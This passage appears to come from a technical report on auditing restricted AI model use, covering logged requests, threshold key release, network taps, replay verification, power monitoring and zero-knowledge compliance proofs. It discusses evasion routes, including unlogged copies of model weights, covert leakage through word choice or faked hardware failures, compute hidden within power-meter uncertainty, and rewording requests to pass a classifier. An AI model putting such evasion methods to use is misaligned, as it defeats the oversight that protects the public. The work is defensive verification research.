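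The researchers ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. Declarations increased the average task time by 0.44 per cent, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. Each declaration took about 43 milliseconds. All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services matched a declaration, and when the researchers made the ledger fail, the software sent nothing. The percentage increase in time is low partly because the AI model was slow. If the model were ten times faster, the same declarations would add about 5 per cent.

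CORDE's guarantees depend on the TEE hardware, so the physical attacks described earlier could defeat them. The design also assumes that the provider won't try anything users could detect, because the provider needs their trust.

### When the user may be the wrongdoer

CORDE protects users' data from the provider. A log of restricted AI use has to protect outsiders from both the user and the operator, so CORDE's design needs several changes for this purpose.

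| | CORDE | Restricted AI use |
|---|---|---|
| What needs an entry | Data leaving for the provider or a third party | Every request and response |
| What the entry contains | The exact data, which the user can read | Commitments and an authorisation reference |
| Who checks it | The user, afterwards | Key holders before use, and an auditor afterwards |
| What deters the operator | Losing users' trust | Key holders' refusal, and penalties |

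For a restricted cyber model, the most important change is to require a log entry for the model's reply to the user. CORDE doesn't treat an encrypted reply as a disclosure, so an exploit could reach the analyst without any declaration.

CORDE also records a reason without evaluating it. In the café demonstration, the reason was "execute the model-selected external tool", which was true but did not indicate that anything was wrong. A system for restricted AI would have to check each request against an authorisation before allowing it.

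### A protocol for the 02:10 request

Suppose five organisations hold shares of a key, and any three can use it together. They might be the authoriser, an audit firm, a university and two foundations in different countries. The cyber model runs in a TEE that has passed attestation, and its software accepts only requests that the holders have helped to unlock. The 02:10 request could then go through these steps:

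1. **Authorisation.** Before any testing starts, the authoriser and the bank both sign A-117, and the operator logs a commitment to it.
2. **Request.** The analyst's computer encrypts the request with a new one-time key, then encrypts that key with the holders' shared public key. It adds a commitment to the text, states the target, refers to A-117 and signs the package.
3. **Approval.** Each holder's software checks the signatures, confirms that A-117 is still valid and compares the stated target with it. At least three holders sign approvals that expire after two minutes.
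4. **Log commitment.** The operator logs the commitment, the authorisation reference and the approvals. Witnesses countersign the new tree head.
5. **Inclusion proof.** The operator sends the holders proof that the entry is in the log and that the log extends the version they last saw.
6. **Key release.** Three holders compute partial results and encrypt them so that only the TEE can read them. Together, these unlock the one-time key for this request and no other.
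7. **Response.** The TEE checks the text against the commitment and runs the model. It adds the hash of the response to the log, and releases the response only after receiving an inclusion proof. It then deletes the one-time key.

If the response is recorded separately from the request and the model fails halfway, the log will contain a request without a response, so an auditor will see that the model produced no output.

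Each approval should apply to one request. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) suggests a suitable format, in which the signature covers the approver's identity, a request number, an expiry time and the facts the approver has checked. Nobody can then reuse an earlier approval for a later request. The operator keeps the signed approvals in the log so others can check them later.

The approval rules should also be simple enough for an auditor to rerun. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) proposes that no AI model take part in the decision, so that the same request, credentials and rules always produce the same answer. An auditor could then repeat a month's decisions and look for differences. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) goes further than ordinary access control, which checks only whether an account has permission. It treats a high-stakes action as valid only if the authority for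 it can be reconstructed from the recorded proof and approvals.

The delay would probably be acceptable. *Before the Tool Call* reports a median decision time of 53 milliseconds. Two log entries at CORDE's speed would bring the total to about 140 milliseconds, plus the time for messages to reach the holders and witnesses. Even if the messages added a second or two, the delay would matter little for a task such as writing an exploit, which can take minutes.

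### Where the protocol breaks

The protocol controls only the copy of the weights inside the TEE, so the operator's staff could still run an unencrypted copy elsewhere. Ryan and Li et al. both start from this problem, that nobody can tell whether a person with a key has used it at home. The log can't rule out such use either. Zhao points out that even checking a log against an independent record can't rule out an action that bypassed both.

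The operator can make a second copy less likely by isolating the weights from the start of training, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest, and encrypting them under the holders' key. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out security controls for AI developers, recommends requiring two authorised people for sensitive operations, especially those involving the model or its keys, and suggests splitting the key between them to enforce this. That would prevent a lone administrator from copying the weights, but not two working together.

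A request with a false purpose can pass every check. Ukani and colleagues' system doesn't try to stop officers who lie to a judge, since the resulting warrant is genuine. Similarly, the analyst could name the bank as the target but paste in a competitor's code. The holders can't read the request, and even a program in the TEE might not identify whose code it is. The bank's signature on A-117 still prevents the firm from inventing the bank's consent. The commitment also fixes what the analyst asked and the stated target before the model answers, so an investigator can compare the two if the competitor is later attacked.

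A log outage stops all use, because the holders won't release a key without an inclusion proof. The holders are less likely to cause an outage. If each is offline 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least three of the five will be available about 99.999 per cent of the time. Requiring all five would reduce this to about 95 per cent. Corruption can also shut a log down permanently, as happened to one of DigiCert's logs in 2021. Similarly, a bad enough crash in CORDE can destroy the ledger's keys, and a replacement can't authenticate the old records.

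The holders therefore need a way to move to a new log, but a dishonest operator could fake a log failure to hide an entry. To prevent this, at least three holders should sign the change, and the new log should begin with the last tree head they accepted from the old one. The operator should also have to give the old entries to an auditor. If it can't, the auditor should treat the period they covered as unaccounted for, much as Ryan's users assume the worst when they can't read the log.

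### Emergency access

Suppose criminals break into the bank at 03:00 on a Sunday, and the firm wants the model to analyse the criminals' software. A-117 covers only testing, and the authoriser is asleep. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* quotes guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, which advises organisations to consider the risks of requiring two people's approval when safety depends on an immediate response.

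Refusing all exceptions could backfire. *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (Kleppmann, 2021) argues that police who can't read encrypted messages turn to hacking tools that provide no accountability, and that an explicit route with safeguards would do less harm. An operator without an emergency route might likewise keep an unlogged copy of the model, which would be worse than a controlled exception.

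The safest exception for emergencies would require fewer approvals but keep the log entry. Two holders could be enough if at least one was in another country. They would need a separate key, because two shares of the ordinary key can't unlock the model. The emergency key could unlock only a version of the model restricted to defensive work, such as analysing malicious software, and each approval could expire after four hours.

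To keep emergency approvals from becoming routine, the holders' software could count them in the log and refuse a fourth in any quarter. Green and colleagues envisage similar limits, such as a maximum number of targets, in the policy that every warrant must satisfy. Every emergency approval would also alert all five holders, the bank and the auditor. If the firm and the approving holders did not explain the approval in writing within three days, the emergency key would stop working until they did. The operator could publish the number of emergencies each quarter, so outsiders could notice a rise without learning which banks were under attack.

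An emergency during a log outage is riskier, because no outsider can see the entry at the time. The holders could each keep a signed record and allow up to ten requests this way. After ten, they would refuse every further request, including emergencies, until the log was working again and contained all ten.

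## Proving that no use was left out of the log

The protocol for the 02:10 request controls only one copy of the model. The unlogged 02:40 request, aimed at a different bank, could have gone to another copy. A large trained model is a file of perhaps a terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive, and copying it leaves no trace in the original.

This makes completeness the hardest of the four claims to prove. An auditor can test authenticity, integrity and conformity by examining entries in the log. To test completeness, the auditor has to know about every computer that could have run the model, and what each of them did. The subgoals in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggest a proof in four steps:

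1. Establish that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.
2. Account for everything the known hardware did, by having the operator commit to all of its traffic or computation.
3. Check that the declared work really produced the declared outputs, usually by running a sample of it again.
4. Check that the declared work followed the rules.

The first three steps concern completeness, and the fourth concerns conformity. A failure at any of the first three invalidates the proof that no use was left out. For example, a perfect record of one building's traffic is no evidence about a server in another building.

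### Six layers of verification

The same paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent "layers", or ways for states to check one another's AI computing.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data travelling between chips and compare it with declared uses | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
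| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, which the declared work must add up to | Analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for hidden sites and violations | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

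According to the paper, the three technical layers will probably be circumventable until much more research is done. The three layers that rely on people need much less preparation and can reveal hardware that no device is monitoring. For example, an engineer who set up an unlogged server for an executive might report it.

### Copied and open weights

The six layers are meant for large-scale computing, which the paper defines as thousands of AI chips running for months. A single request needs far less. Eight NVIDIA H200 chips fit in one server and together have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so one or two servers could probably run a terabyte-sized model well enough to write an exploit. Satellite images and electricity bills can help find a secret data centre, but they are unlikely to reveal two servers in an office building.

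Nobody can search every building, so the more promising approach is to show that the weights never left the known hardware. This requires monitoring whatever leaves the data centre and keeping a record from the start of training, because a copy made in the first week is as useful as one made later.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, even this approach fails, because anyone may have a copy. An operator could then prove at most that its own service logged every request. The same problem arises if someone else publishes a model with similar abilities. Even a complete log for the restricted model would no longer cover most uses of the capability.

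### Hashing everything that enters or leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between a data centre's AI chips and the outside world. The device hashes the content of all traffic in both directions and sends the auditor only the hashes. The operator keeps the traffic so it can later show which traffic produced any given hash.

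Neither side has to trust the other's chips, which matters because nobody can reliably prove that a chip contains no hidden circuits. The hashes leave the auditor's device through a passive optical splitter, which can be as simple as two fused glass fibres and gives both sides the same signal. The operator recomputes the hashes to confirm that the auditor is receiving nothing else. The operator's own equipment then retransmits them at controlled times, so that the auditor's device can't leak secrets through its timing. A second splitter lets the auditor confirm that the hashes arrived unaltered.

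An operator could also hide a message outside the content, for example in spare fields of the data packets or in the timing of each packet. The device therefore overwrites those fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Some fields have to be random for security. Each side commits to a number for these fields before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two numbers so that neither side controls the result.

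Some leaks would remain. If auditors have to tolerate small differences in output when they rerun requests, an operator could hide data in the wording. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full load could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a terabyte-sized model in under three days. An operator could also leak about 1 kilobit a day by faking hardware failures.

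Faked failures are too slow a channel for stealing weights, but a restricted cyber model's output can be tiny. A 4-kilobyte (32-kilobit) exploit would take about a month to send through faked failures and less than a thousandth of a second through word choice. A tap is therefore better at stopping model theft than at stopping the secret delivery of one answer.

The design also assumes that data can leave only through the monitored cables, so guards and sensors have to rule out radio signals and people carrying drives. The design doesn't cover undeclared hardware. Nobody has yet tested the complete device. The team's software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers, however, have built similar filters that run at that speed.

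### How an auditor would find the 02:40 request

An auditor who samples only the operator's log will never find the unlogged 02:40 request. A network tap makes it possible to find, because the tap hashes the request's traffic whether or not anyone logs it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft that Cankaya wrote to invite criticism, follows a request through a system that uses such taps.

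The tap hashes slices of traffic without interpreting them. The operator adds a manifest, a list of claims such as "these hashes are the response to request 117". Later the auditor picks hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching traffic into an isolated group of computers inside its own data centre. The group has at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the auditor and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes and the manifest, reruns the model and screens the result for forbidden uses. The group releases a verdict only if all the clusters agree, and the verdict normally reveals nothing about the content.

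If the auditor picked the 02:40 traffic, the operator could hand it over and expose the unlogged request, or refuse and fail the audit. It couldn't substitute harmless traffic, because the hashes wouldn't match. A mismatch from rerunning the model is more ambiguous, since it could come from a false claim or a technical fault. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate such mismatches, so that a cheat can't blame every one on a malfunction.

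### Why identical requests give different answers

Rerunning a request, known as replay, should expose a false record, but the same model can respond differently to the same request. One reason is that models are usually set to pick words partly at random. The operator therefore has to record the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices.

The other reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00 + 0.004, it rounds the result to 1.00, and the same happens when it adds the second 0.004. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. GPUs add huge numbers of values in parallel, and the order of addition depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests being processed together (the batch size). When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny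 difference can change which one the model picks. Each later word depends on the words before it, so the rest of the output can change too.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested whether these differences are truly random. Repeated runs of two widely used programs for serving models matched to the last bit when the type of chip, software, number format, batch size and division of work between chips were the same. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software let parallel calculations finish in any order. In the case Cankaya examined closely, a different software component fixed the problem. Most of the settings stay fixed while a service is running. Batch size changes, but recording it takes only one extra whole number for each step of the computation.

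The text of the other requests in the batch never affected the result. An auditor who knew how many requests shared the GPU could therefore replay the 02:10 request without reading any other customer's text.

An auditor doesn't need the same chips as the operator to replay a computation. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs, and checked it on a full pass through a 4-billion-parameter model. The program isn't optimised for speed, but that matters less if auditors replay only a sample. An operator could instead use software whose results don't depend on batch size, although one version reduced throughput by about 20 per cent.

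Exact replay either reproduces the recorded response or doesn't, so an operator can't dismiss a discrepancy as noise. A match shows that the recorded model, request and settings produce that response, but it isn't evidence that anyone authorised the request.

### The inference ledger

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to detect a compromised server that hides stolen weights in its responses. Weight theft matters for completeness because a stolen copy can run where there is no log.

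In one design, the gateway between the server and its users records every request, response and seed, along with the versions of the model and code. A separate verification server replays a random sample. It feeds the whole recorded text through the model in one pass and checks whether the model could plausibly have picked each word with that seed. Processing text in one pass is usually three to ten times faster than writing a response.

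One proposal is to protect the records with an "inference ledger", a Merkle tree with an entry for each response, and a similar "model ledger" for versions of the model. Other systems keep the hashes they have seen and periodically check that these are still in the ledgers, so an attacker would have to break into many systems at once to delete an entry.

The team tested the replay method on four open models with up to 30 billion parameters, using 500 real user prompts. On the largest model, the method limited the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of what unmonitored text could carry. Stealing a terabyte-sized model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false-positive rate is below 1 per cent according to the paper's abstract and 0.01 per cent according to its main text.

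Rinberg and colleagues' results assume that the log contains every message, which a completeness proof would have to show, and that no response can leave without a matching request. They also assume that the verification server is honest, which is reasonable for a company defending itself against a hacker but not for an outsider who suspects the company. The ledger would need something like the network tap to catch responses that nobody entered in it.

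Replay also does not flag harmful text that the model itself wrote. If the 02:40 exploit had gone through the gateway as an ordinary response, the replayed output would have matched it perfectly, and only someone who compared the request with an authorisation would have noticed the problem.

### What electricity use reveals

Every calculation uses energy, so a power meter outside the chips allows compute accounting without relying on receipts from the operator's own machines.

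The difficulty is that the energy needed for a calculation varies with the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work this uncertainty allows. Leaving out a smaller term for cooling and other overheads, the limit set by energy is

hidden work = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden

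An operator can hide work from an auditor who checks the log against energy use if the auditor overestimates the energy the declared work needs. Suppose the declared work uses half the machine's capacity and could plausibly need between 1.0 and 1.3 units of energy per operation, while hidden work needs at least 0.6. The operator can run the declared work at 1.0, let the auditor assume 1.3, and use the difference for hidden work that takes up to 0.5 × (1.3 − 1.0) / 0.6, or 25 per cent, of the machine's capacity. The hidden work must also fit in the time the declared work leaves free.

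Measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips showed that, in the worst case, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The worst case combines assumptions that may not all hold at once, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy still hid at least 41 per cent.

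If the auditor could rerun the declared work under observed conditions, and the operator accepted further restrictions, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent at best. That would make it hard to hide a large training run, but a data centre with capacity for ten million similar requests a day could still leave up to 590,000 of them out of the log.

A meter can also record the pattern of electricity use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the supply of one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the patterns of three declared activities (reading prompts, generating text and idling) and flagged anything different. Without any examples of forbidden work, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of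 training that alternated with declared work, typically within three seconds. In 8.8 hours of declared work, it raised one false alarm.

The method depends on honest examples of the declared work. When training made up about 5 per cent of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed all of the hidden training that most resembled declared work, and it raised no extra false alarms that might have warned the auditor. Auditors therefore need to supervise the recordings and later test the monitor with training they run themselves. The recordings should also span several days, because a monitor that used a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29 per cent of text generation on other days.

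Kimpson didn't test whether this method could tell permitted inference from forbidden inference, and it seems very unlikely that it could. An alarm means only that the chip did something unlike the declared work. Writing an exploit for the agreed bank and writing one for another bank involve the same model and the same kinds of calculation, so both would look like declared text generation. The method might still reveal that somebody was retraining a restricted model to remove its safeguards, since the experiment included fine-tuning. But the experiment used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, so the method may not work as well in a real data centre.

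### What a random sample can show

Replaying every request would be expensive, so most of these proposals rely on sampling. Suppose a share p of the committed records is false, and an auditor checks k records chosen at random after the operator has committed to them all. Each check misses the false records with probability 1 − p, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1 per cent of records are false and the auditor makes 3,200 checks, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.999^3,200, or about 96 per cent. This chance hardly depends on the total number of records, which makes sampling attractive for large services. The table shows the results of the same 3,200 checks for a service that handles ten million requests a day.

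| False records among ten million | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 27% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.03% |

The auditor would have to check five million records to have an even chance of finding a single false one. An operator that hid one request every day for a year would still have about an 89 per cent chance of escaping detection.

The formula also assumes that each check gives a definite answer. If replay gives only statistical evidence, one odd response may have a harmless cause, and the auditor may need many odd responses to show that something is wrong. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that when 1 per cent of messages are bad, 460 checks give a 99 per cent chance of drawing at least one bad message, but the same chance of drawing at least 100 requires 12,460 checks.

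Even a strong audit can leave room for a lot of misuse. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day, with 100 GPUs set aside for zero-knowledge proofs. At the speed researchers have achieved with a 13-billion-parameter model, those 100 could prove about 11,000 responses a day. If every proof succeeded, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules, which would still allow up to nearly five million violations a day.

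Sampling is therefore good evidence against bulk misuse, such as routinely serving unapproved customers. It may also deter an operator that would have to cheat repeatedly to gain anything. But it is almost no evidence that a particular dangerous request didn't happen, and a 0.03 per cent chance of detection would do little to deter an executive who needs only one exploit.

An operator could improve these odds by running the restricted model on separate hardware with its own tap. Cankaya suggests the monitored unit could be as small as a few hundred chips. If that unit handled 5,000 requests a day, 3,200 checks would have a 64 per cent chance of including the 02:40 request. Checking all 5,000 would certainly include it, provided the request ran on that hardware and not on a copy of the model elsewhere.

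## Proving compliance without publishing the records

An auditor who checks all 5,000 requests made in a day to a restricted cyber model will see working exploits for unpatched systems. The requests may also contain trade secrets, such as an unreleased product's code, and personal data about a bank's customers. Most of the log therefore has to stay secret, and the public needs another way to check whether the operator kept to its limits. Researchers have worked on the same problem for secret surveillance orders.

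### Sealed court orders

In the United States, a judge can order a technology company to give investigators a user's data. Judges often seal these orders, which hides them from the public, and ban the company from telling the user. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts forget about many sealed orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. He proposed publishing a cover sheet for each order, listing general facts such as the type of data and the length of the seal.

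In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and four colleagues at MIT designed a cryptographic version of this idea. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, everyone involved posts to a public ledger:

1. The judge posts a commitment to the order and the date on which the seal expires.
2. The agency posts a commitment to its request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches a judge's order.
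3. The company checks the judge's signature and compares the request with the agency's commitment. It then posts a commitment to the data it hands over, with a proof that the order covers this data.

If the agency asks for a different account from the one the judge approved, it can't produce a valid proof. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the court to open its commitment, and the court can't substitute a milder order. MIT News points out that the public can also see if the court refuses.

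The team assumed that agencies and companies might cheat. In 2016 authorities had arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. The team did trust courts to follow the procedure, but assumed they might be forgetful or curious about one another's cases.

The researchers built three kinds of proof. The simplest shows that whoever posted a commitment knows what is in it and could open it later. Another shows that two commitments contain the same thing, such as an email address m:

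c₁ = H(r₁ ‖ m) and c₂ = H(r₂ ‖ m)

The two values look unrelated because the random numbers differ. To prove that m is the same in both, the agency needs the judge's random number, so the judge includes it in the sealed order. This proof reveals which order the agency relied on, which may also reveal which judge signed it and when. If that reveals too much, the agency can use the third kind of proof, which shows that its request matches one order in a large group without revealing which.

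All three proofs depend on keys generated from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could prove false statements, so an AI operator shouldn't generate the keys alone. The team suggests that several institutions generate them together, which is safe if at least one of them is honest and destroys its part of the numbers.

### Adding up secret numbers

The public may also want to know how many orders there were in total. Google voluntarily reported receiving 27,850 data requests from US law enforcement in 2016, but outsiders couldn't check that figure. In Frankle's system, the courts compute such totals themselves through secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result from private data without showing the data to one another.

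Suppose three judges issued 7, 12 and 3 orders. Each judge splits their number into three random-looking shares and sends one share to each of three servers. Only the last two digits of a sum count, so the first judge can split 7 into 45, 90 and 72, which add up to 207 and so count as 7.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 45 | 90 | 72 | 7 |
| Judge B | 31 | 8 | 73 | 12 |
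| Judge C | 66 | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 18 | 62 | 22 |

Each server publishes only the total of its column. The three totals add up to 122, which counts as 22, the correct answer. Even if two servers pooled their shares, they couldn't work out how many orders Judge A issued, because the missing share could be any number.

In the full design, the twelve regional federal appeals courts run the servers, and each judge's number stays secret unless all twelve are compromised. A judge sends twelve short messages and can then go offline. The servers can also work out, for example, how many judges ordered data from Google more than ten times, although this takes much more computation.

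### Measured times

The team tested the system on one computer with 16 processor cores and 64 GB of memory, using random data and a separate process for each party.

| Task | Scale | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing a total, with every judge taking a full part | 300 judges | Nearly 8 minutes |
| Computing a total with twelve servers | 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds |
| Creating a proof | Records of 16 to 1,232 bytes | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
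| Checking that two commitments match | Largest records | A few milliseconds |
| Checking a match with one order in a group | 1,000 orders | 338 milliseconds |

The test of totals covered the whole federal judiciary, about 900 judges. Questions with a cut-off, such as "more than ten times", were slower. The twelve servers handled nearly 250 judges in about the time the ordinary method needed for 35, and large runs took tens of minutes. The times for the twelve servers don't include sending them the shares, and a test on one computer avoids the delays of a real network. The extra time hardly matters for statistics that come out once or twice a year.

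Each proof is small, at 287 bytes plus the commitments it refers to, but takes a couple of minutes to generate. That is fine for a court order that takes days to arrange. It would be a problem for an AI operator, because at two minutes each, proofs for 5,000 requests would keep that computer busy for about a week.

The more serious weakness is that people can leave things out of the ledger. Frankle and colleagues concede that technology alone can't make records match events. Their design gives each party a reason to report the other, because a company can see whether the agency posted its request and the agency can see whether the company posted its response. If the two collude, they can post nothing or post matching false entries. The design then relies on the trial judge, who can check the ledger when prosecutors present the data as evidence. Restricted AI has no equivalent check, because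 a misused exploit may never come before a judge.

### Secret rules

Sometimes the rules are secret as well as the records. The US court that oversees national security surveillance, for example, meets in secret. Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, proposed a system that lets an agency prove that hidden records comply with hidden rules. The system also prevents back-dating, and one version can charge an agency a fee for breaking a rule without revealing what the agency did. The researchers designed it to run on the Ethereum blockchain.

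Suppose a government decides who may use the most dangerous cyber capabilities by consulting a classified list of techniques and countries. It could publish a cryptographic commitment to the list on 1 March and later prove that every approval that month complied with it. The government then couldn't rewrite the list in April to excuse an approval it gave in March.

However, the public would not know whether the list forbade anything, because a rule that allowed everything would produce equally valid proofs. Someone the public trusts, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, would have to read the list and countersign the commitment. Proofs about secret rules are therefore much weaker evidence than proofs about published ones.

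### What an operator could prove about March

In the running example, the authoriser posts a commitment to A-117, and the firm and the operator post commitments to the request and the response. At the end of March, the operator could then prove these statements to the public:

| Statement | What the proof compares |
|---|---|
| Every invocation in the log cites a valid authorisation | The caller, model and stated target in each entry with those in a signed authorisation |
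| No invocation in the log came after its authorisation expired | The time of each entry with the expiry date |
| The totals for each tier match the published figures | The tier recorded in each entry with the totals |

For the first statement, the operator could show that the 02:10 entry matches one authorisation among hundreds without revealing that it was A-117. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) outlines a similar proof that ties together the caller, the particular request, its context and the policy, so the operator couldn't reuse it for another request. The list of authorisations would also have to show which ones the authoriser had revoked.

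The second statement requires a comparison between two hidden numbers. This is easier with a type of commitment that supports arithmetic:

C = vG + rH

Here v is the hidden number, r is a random number, and G and H are fixed public values from a kind of arithmetic that nobody can feasibly reverse. Subtracting the commitment to the entry's time from the commitment to the expiry time gives a commitment to the time left. At 02:10 on 12 March, A-117 had 28,670 minutes left until midnight at the end of 31 March. The operator proves only that the hidden difference is between 0 and about 4.3 billion, the range that fits in 32 bits. If A-117 had already expired, the difference would be negative, which this arithmetic turns into a positive number too large for that range, so the proof would fail.

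Such proofs now need little computation and storage. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, measured 6.2 milliseconds to create a 608-byte proof of a 32-bit comparison and 1 millisecond to check it on a single ordinary processor. Creating proofs for a day's 5,000 requests would therefore take about 31 seconds, and storing them would take about 3 MB.

The third statement uses the same type of commitment, because adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum. Each entry could contain a hidden 1 for its own tier and a hidden 0 for every other tier, with a proof that the values are valid. Anyone could add up the Red Team commitments for March, and the operator would reveal only the sum. *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, 2025) describes a related system in which AI agents prove how many tokens they used without showing their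 messages. Checking the proofs took less than 4.14 per cent of the resources used for the communication itself.

Companies' published totals don't currently come with such proofs. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). A proof could show that a figure like this matches a log. Readers would still need a second figure, such as the number of cases OpenAI's reviewers considered, to judge whether 200 was a lot.

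Several operators could also publish a joint total without showing competitors their own figures, by using servers as in the courts' design. At least three would have to take part, since with only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. They would also need to prove that their inputs matched their logs. Frankle's system relies on judges to enter the right numbers, but relying on companies to do so would be unwise because they want to appear compliant.

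These statements cover only what is in the log, so they can all be true even though the 02:40 request was never logged. The hidden data can also be wrong from the start. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and suggests having the data's original source sign the commitment. For A-117, the authoriser could sign the commitment to the expiry date so that the operator couldn't invent a later one.

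The operator records the time of each request, but witnesses can limit how far the operator can falsify it. Suppose the operator answers a request on 1 April and dates it 31 March. The entry will be missing from the last tree head that witnesses countersigned on 31 March, so an auditor will know that the operator added it later.

### Why purpose needs a reader

The operator can't prove that the purpose of the 02:10 request was defensive. It could add a "purpose" field to the log and prove that every entry contains the word "defensive", but this would show only what users had typed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that permissions whose limits depend on meaning can't be reduced to numerical ranges. A proof can compare two dates because "later" has an agreed definition, but no such formula exists for whether someone wants to repair a login server or steal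 from the bank.

An operator could instead have an AI classifier read each request and prove that the classifier labelled it "defensive". Proving the output of a large classifier takes a lot of computation, though a TEE could do it with less. Either method would show only how the classifier labelled the request. An analyst who knew how the classifier worked could reword a malicious request until it passed, and the proof would still be valid. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) treats zero-knowledge proofs as evidence about well-defined computations, and leaves auditors to assess that evidence against the rules.

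Someone, or some software, therefore has to read the request itself. Even that may not be enough, because if the analyst asks how to avoid alerting the bank's security staff, the request could be part of an agreed test or preparation for a theft. A human auditor could look at the firm's contract, the analyst's other requests that week and the report the firm gave the bank. A report describing the flaw in the login server would be good evidence that the work was legitimate.

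Software can scan every request and pass suspicious ones to human reviewers. The reviewers should also read a random sample of the rest, because otherwise they won't learn what the software misses.

### The privacy cost of logging

Content must be stored somewhere for readers to access it, and logging every request creates a surveillance archive. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete audit trail may contain health records, legally privileged documents and data about people not involved in the work. Showing these to an auditor could break the privacy rules the audit is supposed to check. Gopalakrishna calls ordinary logs a "shadow database" because they contain a second copy of the sensitive data.

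A year of requests to a cyber model from banks and power companies would be a guide to breaking into them. A government could also demand the records to find out which companies or campaign groups had tested their security and what the results were.

The objection is strongest against logging everybody. Users of restricted models are far fewer than ordinary users, and they have applied for access, so an operator can make logging a condition of approval. Logging only these users would miss someone who got past the safeguards on an ordinary account, but that gap is probably worth accepting, because closing it would mean keeping the conversations of a huge number of people to catch a few.

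Several measures can reduce the risk to people whose requests the operator does log. The operator's software can encrypt each text to an auditor's key inside a TEE, so that a thief who copies the log can't read it. Thieves would then have reason to target the auditor's key, which is a reason to split it among several holders and record each use. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, stores only hash commitments to sensitive values in the log, which allows later disclosure without keeping personal data in bulk. The firm would then keep the text of the 02:10 request and produce it on demand. Losing the text would have to count as a failed audit, because a dishonest firm would otherwise discard any text it didn't want to disclose.

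Deleting texts after 30 days limits how much anyone can steal. At 5,000 requests a day, the archive would contain 150,000 texts at any time, compared with 1.8 million if the operator kept them for a year. The operator could keep flagged texts longer, and every commitment permanently, for later investigations. Outsiders would still have to rely partly on the operator's word that it had deleted the texts. Goldwasser and Park's system includes what they call accountable deletion, but an operator can always copy a file before deleting it.

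Delayed disclosure suits software flaws, because an exploit loses most of its value once the bank has repaired its server. The log entry could include a disclosure date, as the judge's entry does in Frankle's system. Anyone could then list the overdue entries and ask why they were late. Personal data doesn't become harmless in the same way, so the operator would have to remove it before publication.

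Posting a commitment can reveal information even though its contents are hidden. Frankle and colleagues point out that in an area with little crime, a criminal organisation could be alerted when a judge posts one. Attackers might likewise infer from a burst of entries at 03:00 that a bank had noticed them. To hide such patterns, the operator could post entries in regular batches of a fixed size, padded with dummy entries, and publish totals quarterly rather than daily. The dummies would need their own label, hidden like the other entries' contents, so that they could be excluded from the totals.

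### Private Safety Processing

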